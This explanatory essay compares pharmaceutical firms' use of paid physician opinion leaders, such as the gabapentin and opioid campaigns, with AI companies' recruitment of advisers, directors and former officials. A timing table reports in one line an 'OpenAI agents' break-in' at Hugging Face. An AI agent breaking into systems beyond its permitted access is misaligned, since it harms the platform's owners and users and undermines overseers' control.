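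The case made about 8,000 pages of documents public, and Steinman, Bero and colleagues (2006) used them in *Narrative review* to reconstruct the gabapentin campaign. They acknowledged that most of the documents came from Franklin's side, and Tokar (2006), in *Drug company documents, now on web, reveal hidden marketing campaign*, noted that three of the four authors had been unpaid expert witnesses for him. But federal prosecutors, who also had witnesses and recorded messages, described much the same campaign. In 2004 Warner-Lambert agreed to plead guilty to two felonies and pay more than $430 million.

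The Department of Justice's *Sentencing Memorandum of the United States* explains Parke-Davis's reasoning. The company considered asking the FDA to approve gabapentin for pain and psychiatric conditions, and expected approval to increase sales. But it thought the patent would soon expire, and cheap copies approved for those uses would also compete with pregabalin, a similar drug it was developing. It therefore chose to sell gabapentin for the new uses without approval. Since it could not lawfully recommend them itself, it needed doctors who would. One planning document listed "groom emerging thought leaders for peer to peer selling" among its strategies.

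At least twenty of these doctors received more than $50,000 each for speaking, and some received more than $250,000. A contractor counted 6,961 meetings of the gabapentin speakers' bureau between 1996 and 2000, an average of nearly four a day. Prosecutors believed unapproved uses of the drug came up at almost all of them. After a training session in January 1996, a manager praised one doctor's comprehensive talk on such uses and added that there was "not much supportive data".

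Parke-Davis also appointed hundreds of doctors as "consultants" and "advisers". In April 1996 it brought about 100 of them to a beach resort in Florida for a weekend that cost about $361,000. Each doctor received $250 on top of travel, lodging and a yacht cruise. The project manager had chosen doctors who prescribed many epilepsy drugs, and she reported afterwards that they had heard "a hard-hitting message about Neurontin". She then sent the sales staff a worksheet for tracking the doctors' prescriptions. The company held more than fifty such meetings in one six-month period, yet hardly any produced a written report of the consultants' advice, which suggests the company did not want it.

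Teaching and publishing served the same purpose. Parke-Davis requested a course on epilepsy drugs for chronic pain, and its staff helped plan it. The education company that ran the course presented itself as independent, but every teacher was a paid consultant to Parke-Davis. The course materials listed the teachers' ties to other drug companies. They also carried a note by each name that there were no significant financial ties to report, which would have misled doctors more than no disclosure.

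*The Stealth Marketing of Neurontin* (2006), a blog post that quotes Steinman and his co-authors at length, reports that Parke-Davis paid communications firms $13,375 to $18,000 for each article about gabapentin. Of that, $1,000 went to the physician or pharmacist who signed the article. One proposal listed twelve articles with their topics, titles and target journals before anyone had chosen the authors. Steinman and his colleagues checked seven published articles and found that six did not mention the author's fee. The signer's name was valuable to the company because readers assumed that the person who signed an article had also decided to write it.

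The company also ran a trial that was useful to it whatever the result. It paid more than 700 physicians $300 for each epilepsy patient they enrolled in a study called STEPS, and they enrolled an average of three each. They raised the dose until the seizures stopped or the patient reached 3,600 mg a day, twice the approved maximum. There was no comparison group. In internal documents, the company described the purpose as teaching doctors to use higher doses and counted a bigger market share as a sign of success. *When Drug Marketing Masqueraded as Scientific Study*, in Psychiatric News, quotes researchers who found that the company planned to use the trial itself, more than its findings, as a key marketing tool. When another trial, of gabapentin used alone for epilepsy, gave a negative result, the marketing team decided not to publish it.

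The experts would have found it hard to stop this. At least once, when a speaker planned to make unfavourable remarks, the company placed people in the audience to ask questions that would bring out the drug's benefits, according to the Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million* (2004). The company could also stop inviting a speaker. Most of the doctors saw little of the campaign beyond their own slides and a resort, and few could have known about the unpublished trial. A critic would have had to give up the income while knowing too little to prove that the campaign as a whole was misleading.

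The share of gabapentin use that was off-label rose from about 15% in 1994 to 94% in 2002. Prosecutors acknowledged that the campaign did not cause all of that rise. Two well-designed trials in 1997 gave doctors a legitimate reason to prescribe the drug for some kinds of nerve pain, and the FDA later approved it for one of them. In a company-sponsored trial for bipolar disorder, a placebo worked at least as well as the drug.

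Pfizer, which had bought Warner-Lambert in 2000, told HealthDay (2006) that it followed the guidelines of the FDA and the American Medical Association. It said doctors who spoke for it had to keep to approved uses, and its advisers contributed clinical experience to trial designs and educational material. Steinman told HealthDay that most physicians were "doing what they think is right".

### Opioids

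Companies that sold opioid painkillers used similar methods for drugs with more dangerous side effects. *Pharmaceutical industry use of key opinion leaders to market prescription opioids* (Gac, Tavares and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 503 documents made public through a lawsuit by the state of Oklahoma. In 2002 an employee of Janssen, which made the fentanyl patch Duragesic, proposed sorting experts into advocates, neutrals and opponents. She counted those who "get hysterical" about abuse of the drugs as opponents. Advocates could be useful in reviewing draft treatment guidelines "with an eye to suitable mention of Duragesic". Sympathetic experts are particularly valuable when they work on guidelines, because doctors who have never heard them speak may follow the guidelines.

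Janssen got the names of 886 national opinion leaders from a survey of 1,000 high-prescribing physicians. Cephalon, which sold a fentanyl lozenge, divided its experts into "good eggs" and "bad eggs". In a draft sales presentation, it estimated that fewer than 100 opinion leaders influenced hundreds of prescribers. Gac and colleagues base their account on 15 of the 503 documents, and companies may never have used some of the presentations. The papers are therefore better evidence of what the companies intended than of what they achieved.

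In November 2001, Janssen convened a Chronic Pain Scientific Advisory Board and asked its members whether it should discuss Duragesic's potential for abuse. According to the summary, they unanimously said no, because they thought such a discussion would be bad for this class of drugs, for patients and for the doctors who prescribed them. Some doctors at the time sincerely worried that fear of addiction was leaving patients in pain. But a company that picks advisers because they favor opioids is likely to get that answer, and it can then keep quiet about a risk with the support of experts.

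Drug companies were also selective about the research they funded. Russell Portenoy, a prominent pain specialist whom the industry had supported, said in a declaration for the opioid lawsuits that companies' research grants for drugs already on sale almost always matched their interest in showing benefits. He said they paid for very little research into abuse and addiction between the 1980s and the 2000s. Even if no single study was biased, this pattern of funding could have left doctors knowing more about pain relief than about dependence.

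Paid speaking was routine business. *Promoting opioids, a story about how to influence medical science and opinions* describes a contract under which Mallinckrodt, another opioid maker, paid $677,110 for 175 speaker programmes in the last three months of 2011, or about $3,900 each.

### What the payments change

American law requires drug and device companies to report what they give to doctors and teaching hospitals. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the big public health insurance programmes, publishes the reports in a database called Open Payments. For 2025, CMS's *Data Overview* gives a total of $14.67 billion from 1,833 companies, including payments to 667,898 physicians. Research accounted for $9.50 billion and ownership stakes for $1.25 billion. The remaining $3.92 billion was for "general payments", which include speaking and consulting fees,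 travel and meals.

Colette DeJong and colleagues used an early release of this database in *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (2016) to study four heavily promoted brand-name drugs that had cheaper alternatives. About 95% of the payments connected with these drugs were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had received one meal had 1.18 times the odds of choosing the promoted cholesterol drug over its rivals, and 2.18 times the odds of choosing the promoted antidepressant. The odds ratios for the other two drugs fell in between, and the differences were larger among doctors who had accepted more meals.

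In 2021 Aaron Mitchell and colleagues reviewed 36 such studies. Thirty found a positive association between payments and prescribing in every analysis they ran, and the other six had both positive and null results. This shows that the pattern is real, but not what causes it. Companies seek out doctors who already like their products, so the pattern would appear even if the meals changed nothing.

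The 2021 paper *Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* compared 102,590 physicians, matched so that those who had taken money in 2016 resembled those who had not. In 2017, the paid doctors' prescriptions led to an average of 57.8 more insurance claims each, but their claims had grown by only 2.4 more than the others' since 2016. Some of the 57.8-claim gap may be the effect of payments in 2016 or earlier. Much of it could equally reflect which doctors the companies chose to pay, so it is a poor estimate of what a payment does.

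Carey, Lieber and Miller (2021), in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, compared paid and unpaid doctors month by month. The two groups' prescribing had followed the same trend before the payment, but in the months just after it, the paid doctors prescribed more of the company's drug. If companies had only picked doctors whose enthusiasm was already growing, the groups should have diverged earlier. An early version of the paper also tracked patients who changed prescribers, and found that they tended to spend more on a firm's products when the firm was paying their prescriber.

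In *No Free Lunch?*, Grennan, Myers and colleagues separated the effect of payment from the companies' choice of doctors. They used the fact that when teaching hospitals restrict payments to their own staff, payments to other doctors change too, for reasons unrelated to those doctors' opinions of a drug. They found that payments raised prescribing for an important class of heart drugs, and that companies aimed them at doctors who responded strongly.

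Richard Tiner, medical director of the British industry's trade association, told Moynihan that the fees were payment for work done and that opinion leaders were free to discuss rival medicines. The American Medical Association's position, as Healthcare Brew (2026) summarised it, is that payments do not necessarily imply undue influence. Trials do need doctors who treat the disease, and nearly two-thirds of the 2025 money was for research, although STEPS shows that a company can pay for marketing under that heading. Companies do pay doctors who already favour their drugs, which explains part of the association between payment and prescribing, but the newer studies show that the payment then increases prescribing further.

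Harm to patients is harder to show. Carey and colleagues found that payments had little effect on the quality of the drugs doctors chose, and that paid doctors switched patients to generics as quickly as other doctors when five major drugs lost their patents. The working-paper version of *No Free Lunch?* estimated that high prices made doctors prescribe too little of the heart drugs, and that payments moved prescribing closer to the best level. More prescribing is a benefit only when the drug deserves wider use, and the same methods were used to sell gabapentin for bipolar disorder, where wider use was not justified.

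Of the 1,756 cancer specialists in *How often do oncologists receive industry payments from competing companies?*, 616 had received payments connected with all three rival drugs of one class. These doctors wrote 93.5% of their prescriptions in that class for the market leader, compared with 97.3% among doctors who had received no payments. Being paid by every competitor may leave an expert fairly neutral between their products, but it does not make the expert neutral about whether a patient should take a drug at all.

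Most of this research measures how payments, usually small ones, affect the doctors who receive them. The effect on colleagues who listen to a well-paid expert matters most for endorsement, but public research measures it less well. The best evidence for it comes from companies such as Merck, which had commercial reasons to measure it accurately. For opioids, *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* (Gharbia, Iladiva and colleagues, 2026) found associations between industry contacts and prescribing but could not establish that one caused the other.

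### Does disclosure help?

Congress passed the Physician Payments Sunshine Act in 2010, and the first data in its Open Payments register covered the last five months of 2013. In 2026 companies must report any payment of $13.82 or more to a doctor, and smaller ones too if the doctor's total for the year exceeds $138.13. No comparable register covers AI companies' advisers.

Making payments public changed some behaviour. Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, compared payments across ten states and found that the law significantly reduced both the amount companies spent on doctors' meals and the number of doctors they fed. Their main analysis found no significant effect on travel payments. Total general payments have also continued to rise, from the $3.33 billion that CMS (2025) reported for 2024 to $3.92 billion the next year. Meals may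 have fallen because doctors are most embarrassed to see them listed, or because companies find them easiest to give up.

The database does let outsiders check what companies and experts say about the payments between them. Janssen reported in litigation that it had paid one pain specialist about $37,000 in 2014. Gac and colleagues looked the doctor up and found payments of $49,409 from Janssen that year and $240,170 from all drug companies. Nobody could have checked the gabapentin teachers this way in the 1990s.

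*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, tested how doctors respond to funding disclosures. The researchers sent American internists summaries of invented trials of invented drugs, varying the quality of the trial and the funder. The 269 who replied could tell good trials from bad, but they marked down trials that disclosed industry funding, including the most rigorous ones. They were only about half as willing to prescribe a drug when industry had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. This gives companies a further reason to want an academic's name at the top of a paper, and it means that doctors may neglect good evidence because of who paid for it.

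*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, found that telling people about an adviser's incentive to mislead can make their judgments worse. People guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. The advisers with an incentive to mislead suggested about $20 on average when the estimators didn't know about the incentive, and about $24 when they did. The estimators who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough. Guesses rose from roughly $17 to $18, and the estimators who had been warned did worse than those who had not.

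Advisers who have disclosed a conflict of interest may feel freer to exaggerate, and may also raise their figure because they expect the listener to discount it. The experiment used students and coins, and doctors have professional standards and malpractice suits to consider. Still, it suggests why Kesselheim's result is more hopeful. His summaries were fixed in advance, so disclosure could change only the reader's judgement, whereas a dinner speaker can adjust the talk after showing the slide of conflicts. Sismondo describes a star psychiatrist who told a conference, with apparent pride, that in the past decade he had consulted for the maker of every drug developed for depression or bipolar disorder. A researcher told him that doctors hearing such a list commonly think, "I wish I were like him."

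### Rules that give experts some control

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many journals follow, requires an author to have made a substantial contribution to the work, drafted the paper or revised it critically, approved the final version and accepted responsibility for it. Signing a company's article for $1,000 would not count as authorship under these rules. But an expert who comments on a finished draft and approves it can come close to meeting them, and editors seldom see who wrote what.

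In 2001 the committee's editors announced that they would ask authors of industry-funded studies to confirm that they had full access to the data and controlled the decision to publish. From 2005 they refused to publish trials that had not been publicly registered before enrolling patients. Registration makes it harder to bury a trial, as the marketing team did with the gabapentin study, because outsiders can see that the trial took place and ask for its results. For some years from 2005, *JAMA* also required an academic statistician to independently analyze the data from company-run trials. Companies want to publish in leading journals, so an expert can point to these rules when a company resists following them.

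An independent data monitoring committee has more influence over a company than a speaker or author does. Many large trials have one, particularly where patients may die. In most trials neither doctors nor patients know who is receiving the drug, and the company isn't supposed to know either. The committee sees the results for each group as they accumulate and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The company usually appoints and pays its members, and the law generally lets it reject their advice.

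In practice, it is very hard for a company to reject its trial monitors' advice. In December 2006 the monitors of a trial of about 15,000 patients told Pfizer that 82 people taking its new cholesterol drug, torcetrapib, had died, against 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on the drug, and days earlier its chief executive had praised it to investors. The company stopped the trial at once and abandoned the drug. It might have done the same if it had seen the figures itself, but the monitors made sure that somebody was looking at them. If Pfizer had overruled the monitors, it would have had to justify the decision to the doctors running the trial, the ethics boards that had approved it and the FDA, any of whom could have intervened.

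These monitors are advisers paid by the company, like the doctors at the beach resort. Unlike those doctors, they have the evidence and a defined question to answer, and their sponsor needs outsiders to believe the trial's result. But their influence ends with the trial. A monitoring committee could not have made Parke-Davis publish its negative epilepsy study, or stopped a speaker in Palm Beach from recommending gabapentin for conditions in which the company had hardly tested it.

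## Whom have AI companies recruited, when, and on what terms?

No register like Open Payments covers the people who advise AI companies, so outsiders have to piece together the terms from company announcements, press reports and the British rules on politicians' outside jobs. The table lists prominent appointments from 2025 and 2026, as well as Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary who joined OpenAI's board earlier and left in November 2025.

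| When | Who | Role | Pay | Power | Freedom to speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 to Nov 2025 | Larry Summers | OpenAI director | Nonprofits report directors' pay on their tax returns | Board vote | A director's duty of confidentiality |
| Apr 2025 | Dolores Huerta and four others | OpenAI's nonprofit commission | No figure published | Advice only | Published its own report |
| May 2025 to 2026 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan | Anthropic directors | Reportable once the company filed to sell shares | Board vote | A director's duty of confidentiality |
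| Aug 2025 | Eleven people, mostly former officials | Anthropic's national security council | No figure published | Advice only | No terms published |
| Oct 2025 | Rishi Sunak | Microsoft senior adviser | £741,735 for about 96 hours, to charity | Advice only | Speaks at Microsoft events; no approaches to the UK government until July 2026 |
| Oct 2025 | Rishi Sunak | Anthropic senior adviser | 3,547 shares, first valued at £373,000, for about 70 hours, to charity | Advice only | No approaches to the UK government until July 2026 |
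| Dec 2025 | George Osborne | OpenAI managing director | No figure published | Runs a programme | Speaks for the company |
| Jan and Oct 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Chris Stubbs | Anthropic trustees | No stake in the company | Help elect directors | Outside the company's management |
| Jul 2026 | Dean Ball | Head of an OpenAI policy team | No figure published | Advises its leaders | Speaks as an employee |
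| Sep 2026 | Matt Clifford | A role at Anthropic | No figure published | Unclear | Must keep his public agency's information confidential |
| Sep 2026 | Paul Christiano | Director of OpenAI's nonprofit | Nonprofits report directors' pay on their tax returns | Board vote | Steps back from government work on OpenAI |

Only the directors and trustees have formal power. Sunak is the only adviser on the list whose pay is public, because he is a member of Parliament.

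Some of these recruits are employees, and outsiders are unlikely to mistake them for independent judges. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball* reports that Ball would start on 6 July 2026 as leader of a new team called Strategic Futures, reporting to chief strategy officer Jason Kwon. The team works on catastrophic risk, self-improving AI, job disruption and how AI companies deal with governments. Ball had been a White House adviser and the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which may help OpenAI get a hearing in Washington.

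OpenAI's recruits for state lobbying have similar connections. According to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, they include Jessica Schumer, a former Obama official and the daughter of the Senate Democratic leader, and Caulder Harvill-Childs, who worked for the Republican speaker of the Georgia House. Axios credits OpenAI with already influencing AI transparency laws in California and New York. This is ordinary lobbying, and it depends more on access than on appearing independent.

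Employees usually know far more about a company than its outside advisers do. Sunak, for example, works 70 hours a year for Anthropic, or about 80 minutes a week. But an employee who criticises the company in public risks their livelihood, whereas Sunak would risk only one of several part-time jobs.

### OpenAI's nonprofit commission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board controlled the business that sells ChatGPT. At the end of 2024 the company proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose) and end the nonprofit's control of it. The plan needed the approval of Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, who oversees charities' assets.

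OpenAI named its nonprofit commission on 15 April 2025, while its planned conversion faced opposition and a deadline. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit*, reported that a group of nonprofits and labour organisations had petitioned Bonta to stop the conversion a week earlier. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, was suing the company, accusing it of betraying its mission, and twelve former employees had asked the judge to let them submit arguments against it. OpenAI also had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to receive the full $40 billion investment led by SoftBank.

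The commission's best-known member was Dolores Huerta, who had co-founded the farm workers' union in California. The others were Monica Lozano, an education philanthropist on Apple's board; Robert Ross, a doctor who had run a large Californian health foundation; and Jack Oliver, a lawyer and political adviser. Daniel Zingale, who had advised three Californian governors, convened the commission. These people would have meant little to AI researchers, but they had influence with the unions, charities and state officials who could obstruct the restructuring.

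OpenAI asked the commission how its nonprofit should spend its money, while the petitioners were asking who should control the company. The Decoder objected when the commission was formed that the amount of charity OpenAI did was not the central issue. Goldman also suspected that the commission was only partly about philanthropy. She quoted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who wrote that the commission's advice would shape the nonprofit "well before the end of 2025", the deadline for the investment.

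On 5 May OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, where the company is incorporated. The attorneys general, who could go to court, are more likely to have caused the change than the commission, which had been at work for three weeks and had published nothing.

The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) reported in July after consulting more than 500 people and 100 organisations. It wrote that OpenAI had given it "unfettered access" to senior researchers and that the commission had initiated every meeting. It also admitted that some communities had doubted the process because of their experience of symbolic consultation.

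Beyond grants, it recommended a binding charter of values, directors whose first loyalty was to the public mission, guaranteed funding from the business, and strict conflict-of-interest rules. It asked for continued oversight by the attorneys general and a fair valuation of any assets transferred to the nonprofit. It also proposed an emergency fund for struggling community groups, term limits for staff who award grants, and an independent public report card on OpenAI and its competitors a year later.

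These were substantial requests, but the commission left OpenAI a lot of discretion. It did not give a figure for a fair valuation, and it often wrote that the nonprofit "may" or "could" do something. It also vouched for the company, writing that after its time with OpenAI's people, especially the researchers, it trusted that their commitment to the mission "runs deep". The researchers may well have been sincere, but they were not the ones negotiating the restructuring with investors.

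In its published reply, OpenAI's board thanked the commission and called its work "valuable input" but did not commit to any recommendation. Newsday noted that the advice was not binding but might give others a standard for judging the company. A day after the report's release, OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community groups, and by December it had awarded $40.5 million to 208 of them. When the restructuring closed in October, the nonprofit kept control and took a stake of about 26% in the business.

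The final structure matches some of what the commission asked for, including oversight by the attorneys general. But the attorneys general had the power to insist on that themselves, so the grants are better evidence of the commission's influence. The grant fund was about 0.125% of the SoftBank-led investment. It helped the groups that received money, but cost OpenAI very little compared with what it stood to lose if the restructuring failed.

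### Rishi Sunak and George Osborne

Sunak, Britain's prime minister until July 2024, hosted the first international AI Safety Summit in 2023 and founded the government institute that tests new AI models. In October 2025 he became a paid, part-time senior adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft, while still a member of Parliament. British rules required former ministers to seek advice on any job they took within two years of leaving office, and to follow that advice. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) on Anthropic and *Advice Letter* (2025) on Microsoft therefore describe the two jobs in some detail.

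The Committee set nearly identical conditions for both jobs. Sunak may never use privileged information from his time in office. For two years after leaving it he could not:

- lobby the British government for the company or use his contacts there to help it;
- advise on bids for government contracts or on the terms of such contracts;
- advise on anything except strategy, economics and geopolitics, or on matters that conflicted with his time as prime minister;
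- initiate any contact with the government on the company's behalf.

The limits on lobbying, contracts and contact expired in July 2026, shortly before the first year of either contract ended. As an MP, Sunak is still subject to Parliament's separate ban on paid lobbying.

The Committee did not think Sunak had made any decision in office in the hope of getting these jobs. His only recorded meeting with Anthropic as prime minister was a round table in May 2023 that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended. Sunak told the Committee that he would work with Anthropic's senior leaders, and he compared the role to an internal think tank. Anthropic agreed that other staff would deal with the British government.

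Microsoft had more at stake in Britain. It had an agreement covering about £9 billion of public spending over five years, and in September 2025 it promised to invest £22 billion in the country. The competition regulator was due to consider in early 2026 whether to investigate Microsoft's power in cloud computing. Sunak, the former prime minister, described this job too as internal, but it included speaking at Microsoft's annual summit and other events.

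These conditions protect the government from improper influence, which was the Committee's purpose. They don't address whether Sunak may criticise his employers in public, or whether either company must respond to his advice. The Committee also wrote that its advice was not an endorsement of the appointments. An outsider could easily mistake clearance under the rules for an independent body's approval of the company.

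Sunak's pay is public because MPs must declare it. UK Parliament (2026) lists 3,547 Anthropic shares over a year, worth £373,000 at the company's private valuation when the contract began, for an estimated 70 hours' work. For Microsoft, UK Parliament (2026) lists £741,735 for an estimated 96 hours. The hourly rates are about £5,300 from Anthropic and £7,700 from Microsoft.

These rates look less remarkable beside his other earnings. TheyWorkForYou's *Rishi Sunak* (2026), a readable copy of the register, shows that the bank Goldman Sachs paid him about £1.1 million for 175 hours, or £6,300 an hour. His speeches earned between £26,000 and £63,000 an hour. AI companies seem to have paid the going rate for a former prime minister, so the sums alone aren't evidence that they paid extra for a safety reputation.

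Sunak has said he will give the pay from both jobs to the Richmond Project, a charity he founded with his wife. This removes most of his personal financial interest, though he may still care how much the charity receives. Pay in shares makes that amount depend on Anthropic's value, and the register shows only the shares' starting value. Investors valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025 and, according to the Associated Press, at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November 2026.

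Osborne's case shows how little the public learns when these rules don't apply. He was Britain's finance minister from 2010 to 2016 and left Parliament in 2017. In December 2025 OpenAI hired him as a managing director to run OpenAI for Countries from London. The programme helps governments build data centres and adopt the company's technology, and the British government had signed an agreement with OpenAI in July. Because Osborne had been out of office for nine years, he needed no advice letter, and as a private citizen he did not have to register his salary.

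Osborne's job is more outward-facing than Sunak's because he deals with governments. But he does this openly, so ministers who meet him know he represents OpenAI.

### Anthropic's national security council

Anthropic (2025) announced its eleven-member National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council on 27 August 2025. Members included the former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester, the former acting defence secretary Patrick Shanahan and the former CIA deputy director David Cohen. Tester had chaired the Senate subcommittee that oversaw $800 billion of defence and intelligence spending.

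The list was carefully balanced between the two parties. Lisa Gordon-Hagerty had run the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons under Donald Trump, and Jill Hruby had run it under Joe Biden. Josh Hodges had advised the Republican speaker of the House on national security, and Mike Kuiken had done the same for the Democratic leader of the Senate. Hodges and Kuiken still served on a commission that advises Congress on China.

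Anthropic said the council would help it find uses for AI in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis, deepen its partnerships with government and develop standards for responsible use. The company already had a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon to build prototypes and was offering its Claude model to all three branches of the federal government for $1. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* described the council as a way to secure the company's place in a sector with a lot of money to spend.

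That is probably right, and Anthropic's own description of the council is similar. Former officials know how agencies buy software and what would make it unsafe to use, which is useful to both Anthropic and the agencies. But the announcement did not make the council responsible for deciding whether Anthropic should accept a military contract, and it did not mention pay, terms of office or confidentiality.

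Richard Fontaine, who heads a security think tank, was a member of both the council and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees elect most of the company's directors. As a trustee he is supposed to help balance commercial success with the company's public mission, while the council was meant to help the company gain a larger role in government.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, responded by declaring the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The council's connections had not prevented the quarrel, but having former defence officials on the council had not made Anthropic give in to the department where some of them used to work.

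### Larry Summers and Matt Clifford

Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary and president of Harvard, joined OpenAI's board in November 2023, when Sam Altman returned as chief executive five days after the previous board had dismissed him. The dismissal had alarmed investors and led staff to threaten to leave. Appointing Summers could reassure both groups that experienced people were now in charge. Unlike an adviser, he also had a vote on the board.

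On 12 November 2025 a congressional committee released correspondence between Summers and Jeffrey Epstein, the financier convicted of sex offences in 2008. They had stayed in touch until 2019. Summers said he was deeply ashamed and would step back from public commitments. He resigned from OpenAI's board on 19 November, three weeks after the company completed its restructuring.

The emails had nothing to do with AI or with how OpenAI behaved. If Summers's name had reassured people only because he had examined the company and found it sound, the emails would not have changed that judgement much. His position became untenable anyway, which suggests that part of an endorser's value lies in mere association, which can also do damage. A more rational explanation is that a director's job is to exercise judgement, and the emails gave people a reason to doubt his.

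Clifford's move to Anthropic caused trouble mainly for the public body he was leaving. He is a British venture capitalist who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money. McDonald (2026), the minister responsible, told the House of Commons science committee that officials had learned of the plan on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. Under these safeguards, Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and the company would gain nothing from information he obtained at ARIA.

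Anthropic's recruitment of Matt Clifford became public on 2 September 2026. The committee's chair wrote to ask questions two days later, and on 6 September Clifford decided to resign from ARIA. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, calculated that the safeguards had lasted five days. Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, and ARIA could not partner with Anthropic during that time. The private safeguards may have been enough to prevent favouritism, but they could not persuade MPs who had not known about them.

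### Do appointments come when companies need legitimacy?

Critics often cite the timing of appointments as evidence of motive. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported suspicions that AI companies were hiring from government to influence regulation. The timing of some appointments relative to other events gives this suspicion some support.

| Appointment | Other events |
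|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit commission, April 2025 | Petition against the restructuring a week earlier; Musk's lawsuit; funding deadline |
| Anthropic's security council, August 2025 | Pentagon agreement in July |
| Sunak at Microsoft, October 2025 | £22 billion investment promise three weeks earlier; possible cloud investigation |
| OpenAI's well-being council, October 2025 | Lawsuit over a teenager's suicide in August; federal inquiry into chatbots in September |
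| Osborne at OpenAI, December 2025 | No obvious crisis; expansion abroad |
| Liddell on Anthropic's board, February 2026 | Dispute with the Pentagon |
| Christiano on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, September 2026 | OpenAI agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July |
| Stubbs as an Anthropic trustee, October 2026 | Papers for a share offering filed five days later |

Seven of the eight appointments came within about three months of a lawsuit, inquiry, large contract, dispute, security failure or share offering. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment on 21 October. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), which companies must submit before selling shares to the public. This looks like the "dressing up" before share offerings that Chen, Hambrick and Pollock found among software companies.

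But large AI companies are rarely free of such events. If they happen at random, four times a year on average, the chance that at least one falls in the three months before any given date is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. Counting the three months afterwards as well raises the chance to 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. Eight appointments made on random dates would then produce about seven matches, the number in the table. Using dates as evidence would require showing that companies appoint eminent people less often in quiet periods, and OpenAI and Anthropic have had few of those.

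Companies also have good reasons to seek advice under pressure. OpenAI needed to decide what its much richer nonprofit should do. A company preparing to list its shares has to find independent directors because stock exchanges require them. Liddell was finance chief of General Motors when it carried out one of the largest share offerings in history.

The audience each recruit was likely to reassure is more informative than the date of recruitment. OpenAI chose Californian labour and charity leaders when Californian labour groups and charities were objecting, and Anthropic chose former defence officials when it was selling to the Pentagon. These matches don't show whether the companies wanted image or expertise, because the people a sceptical audience trusts are often the people who understand it best. Historians could settle that question in the tobacco case because they had the public relations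 firm's own memo about reassuring the public. Without such documents, the work a company gave its recruits is useful evidence. The nonprofit commission looks more like reassurance than the security council does, because OpenAI gave the commission a question that avoided the main dispute.

### What the public can find out about advisers' terms

Even Britain's relatively good disclosure was slow. Sunak registered his Microsoft job in October 2025 but did not register how much it paid until August 2026. He declared the Anthropic shares in January. The Civil Service Commission's *Petitgas, Franck* notes that the Advisory Committee closed on 12 October 2025. Its work on former ministers passed to the prime minister's independent adviser on ethics. After the Clifford affair, McDonald asked his officials to consider stronger procedures for conflicts of interest. That review concerns people in public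 posts and would not make an AI company publish what it pays its advisers.

American law requires much more disclosure about directors than about advisers. Nonprofits must list their directors' pay on tax returns that anyone can read. A company that sells shares to the public must report its directors' pay and its larger dealings with directors, executives and major shareholders. Anthropic came under those rules with its share offering. But a company can usually leave advisers who hold no such position out of the filing, including members of the security council who have no other role in the company.

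The Federal Trade Commission's guidance on endorsements in advertising is the closest federal rule to one covering paid advisers. If an expert recommends a product and has a tie to the seller that would affect how much weight customers give the recommendation, the advertisement must disclose the tie, but not the amount paid. The rule applies only when the expert recommends something, so a company that announces an eminent adviser doesn't have to disclose that it pays them if they never comment on its products.

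## What happened when advisers without formal power objected?

Companies rarely publish what their advisers tell them, so most of what outsiders know about advisers' influence comes from a few groups whose objections became public. OpenAI's council on well-being opposed erotic content in ChatGPT in January 2026. Enough time has passed to see what followed in three older cases: the ethics board of Axon, an American maker of police equipment, most of whose members resigned in 2022; a Google council that lasted nine days in 2019; and the outsiders who reviewed the health business of DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, from 2016 to 2018. None of these advisers had formal power. They could give advice, and some could also talk to the press or leave.

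### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025, two months after a family sued it over a teenager's suicide. Most of the eight members were researchers in fields such as psychology and human-computer interaction. The members included Robert Ross, who had also sat on OpenAI's nonprofit commission. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI promised the members recurring meetings and contact with the teams they would advise. It did not mention pay, and wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make".

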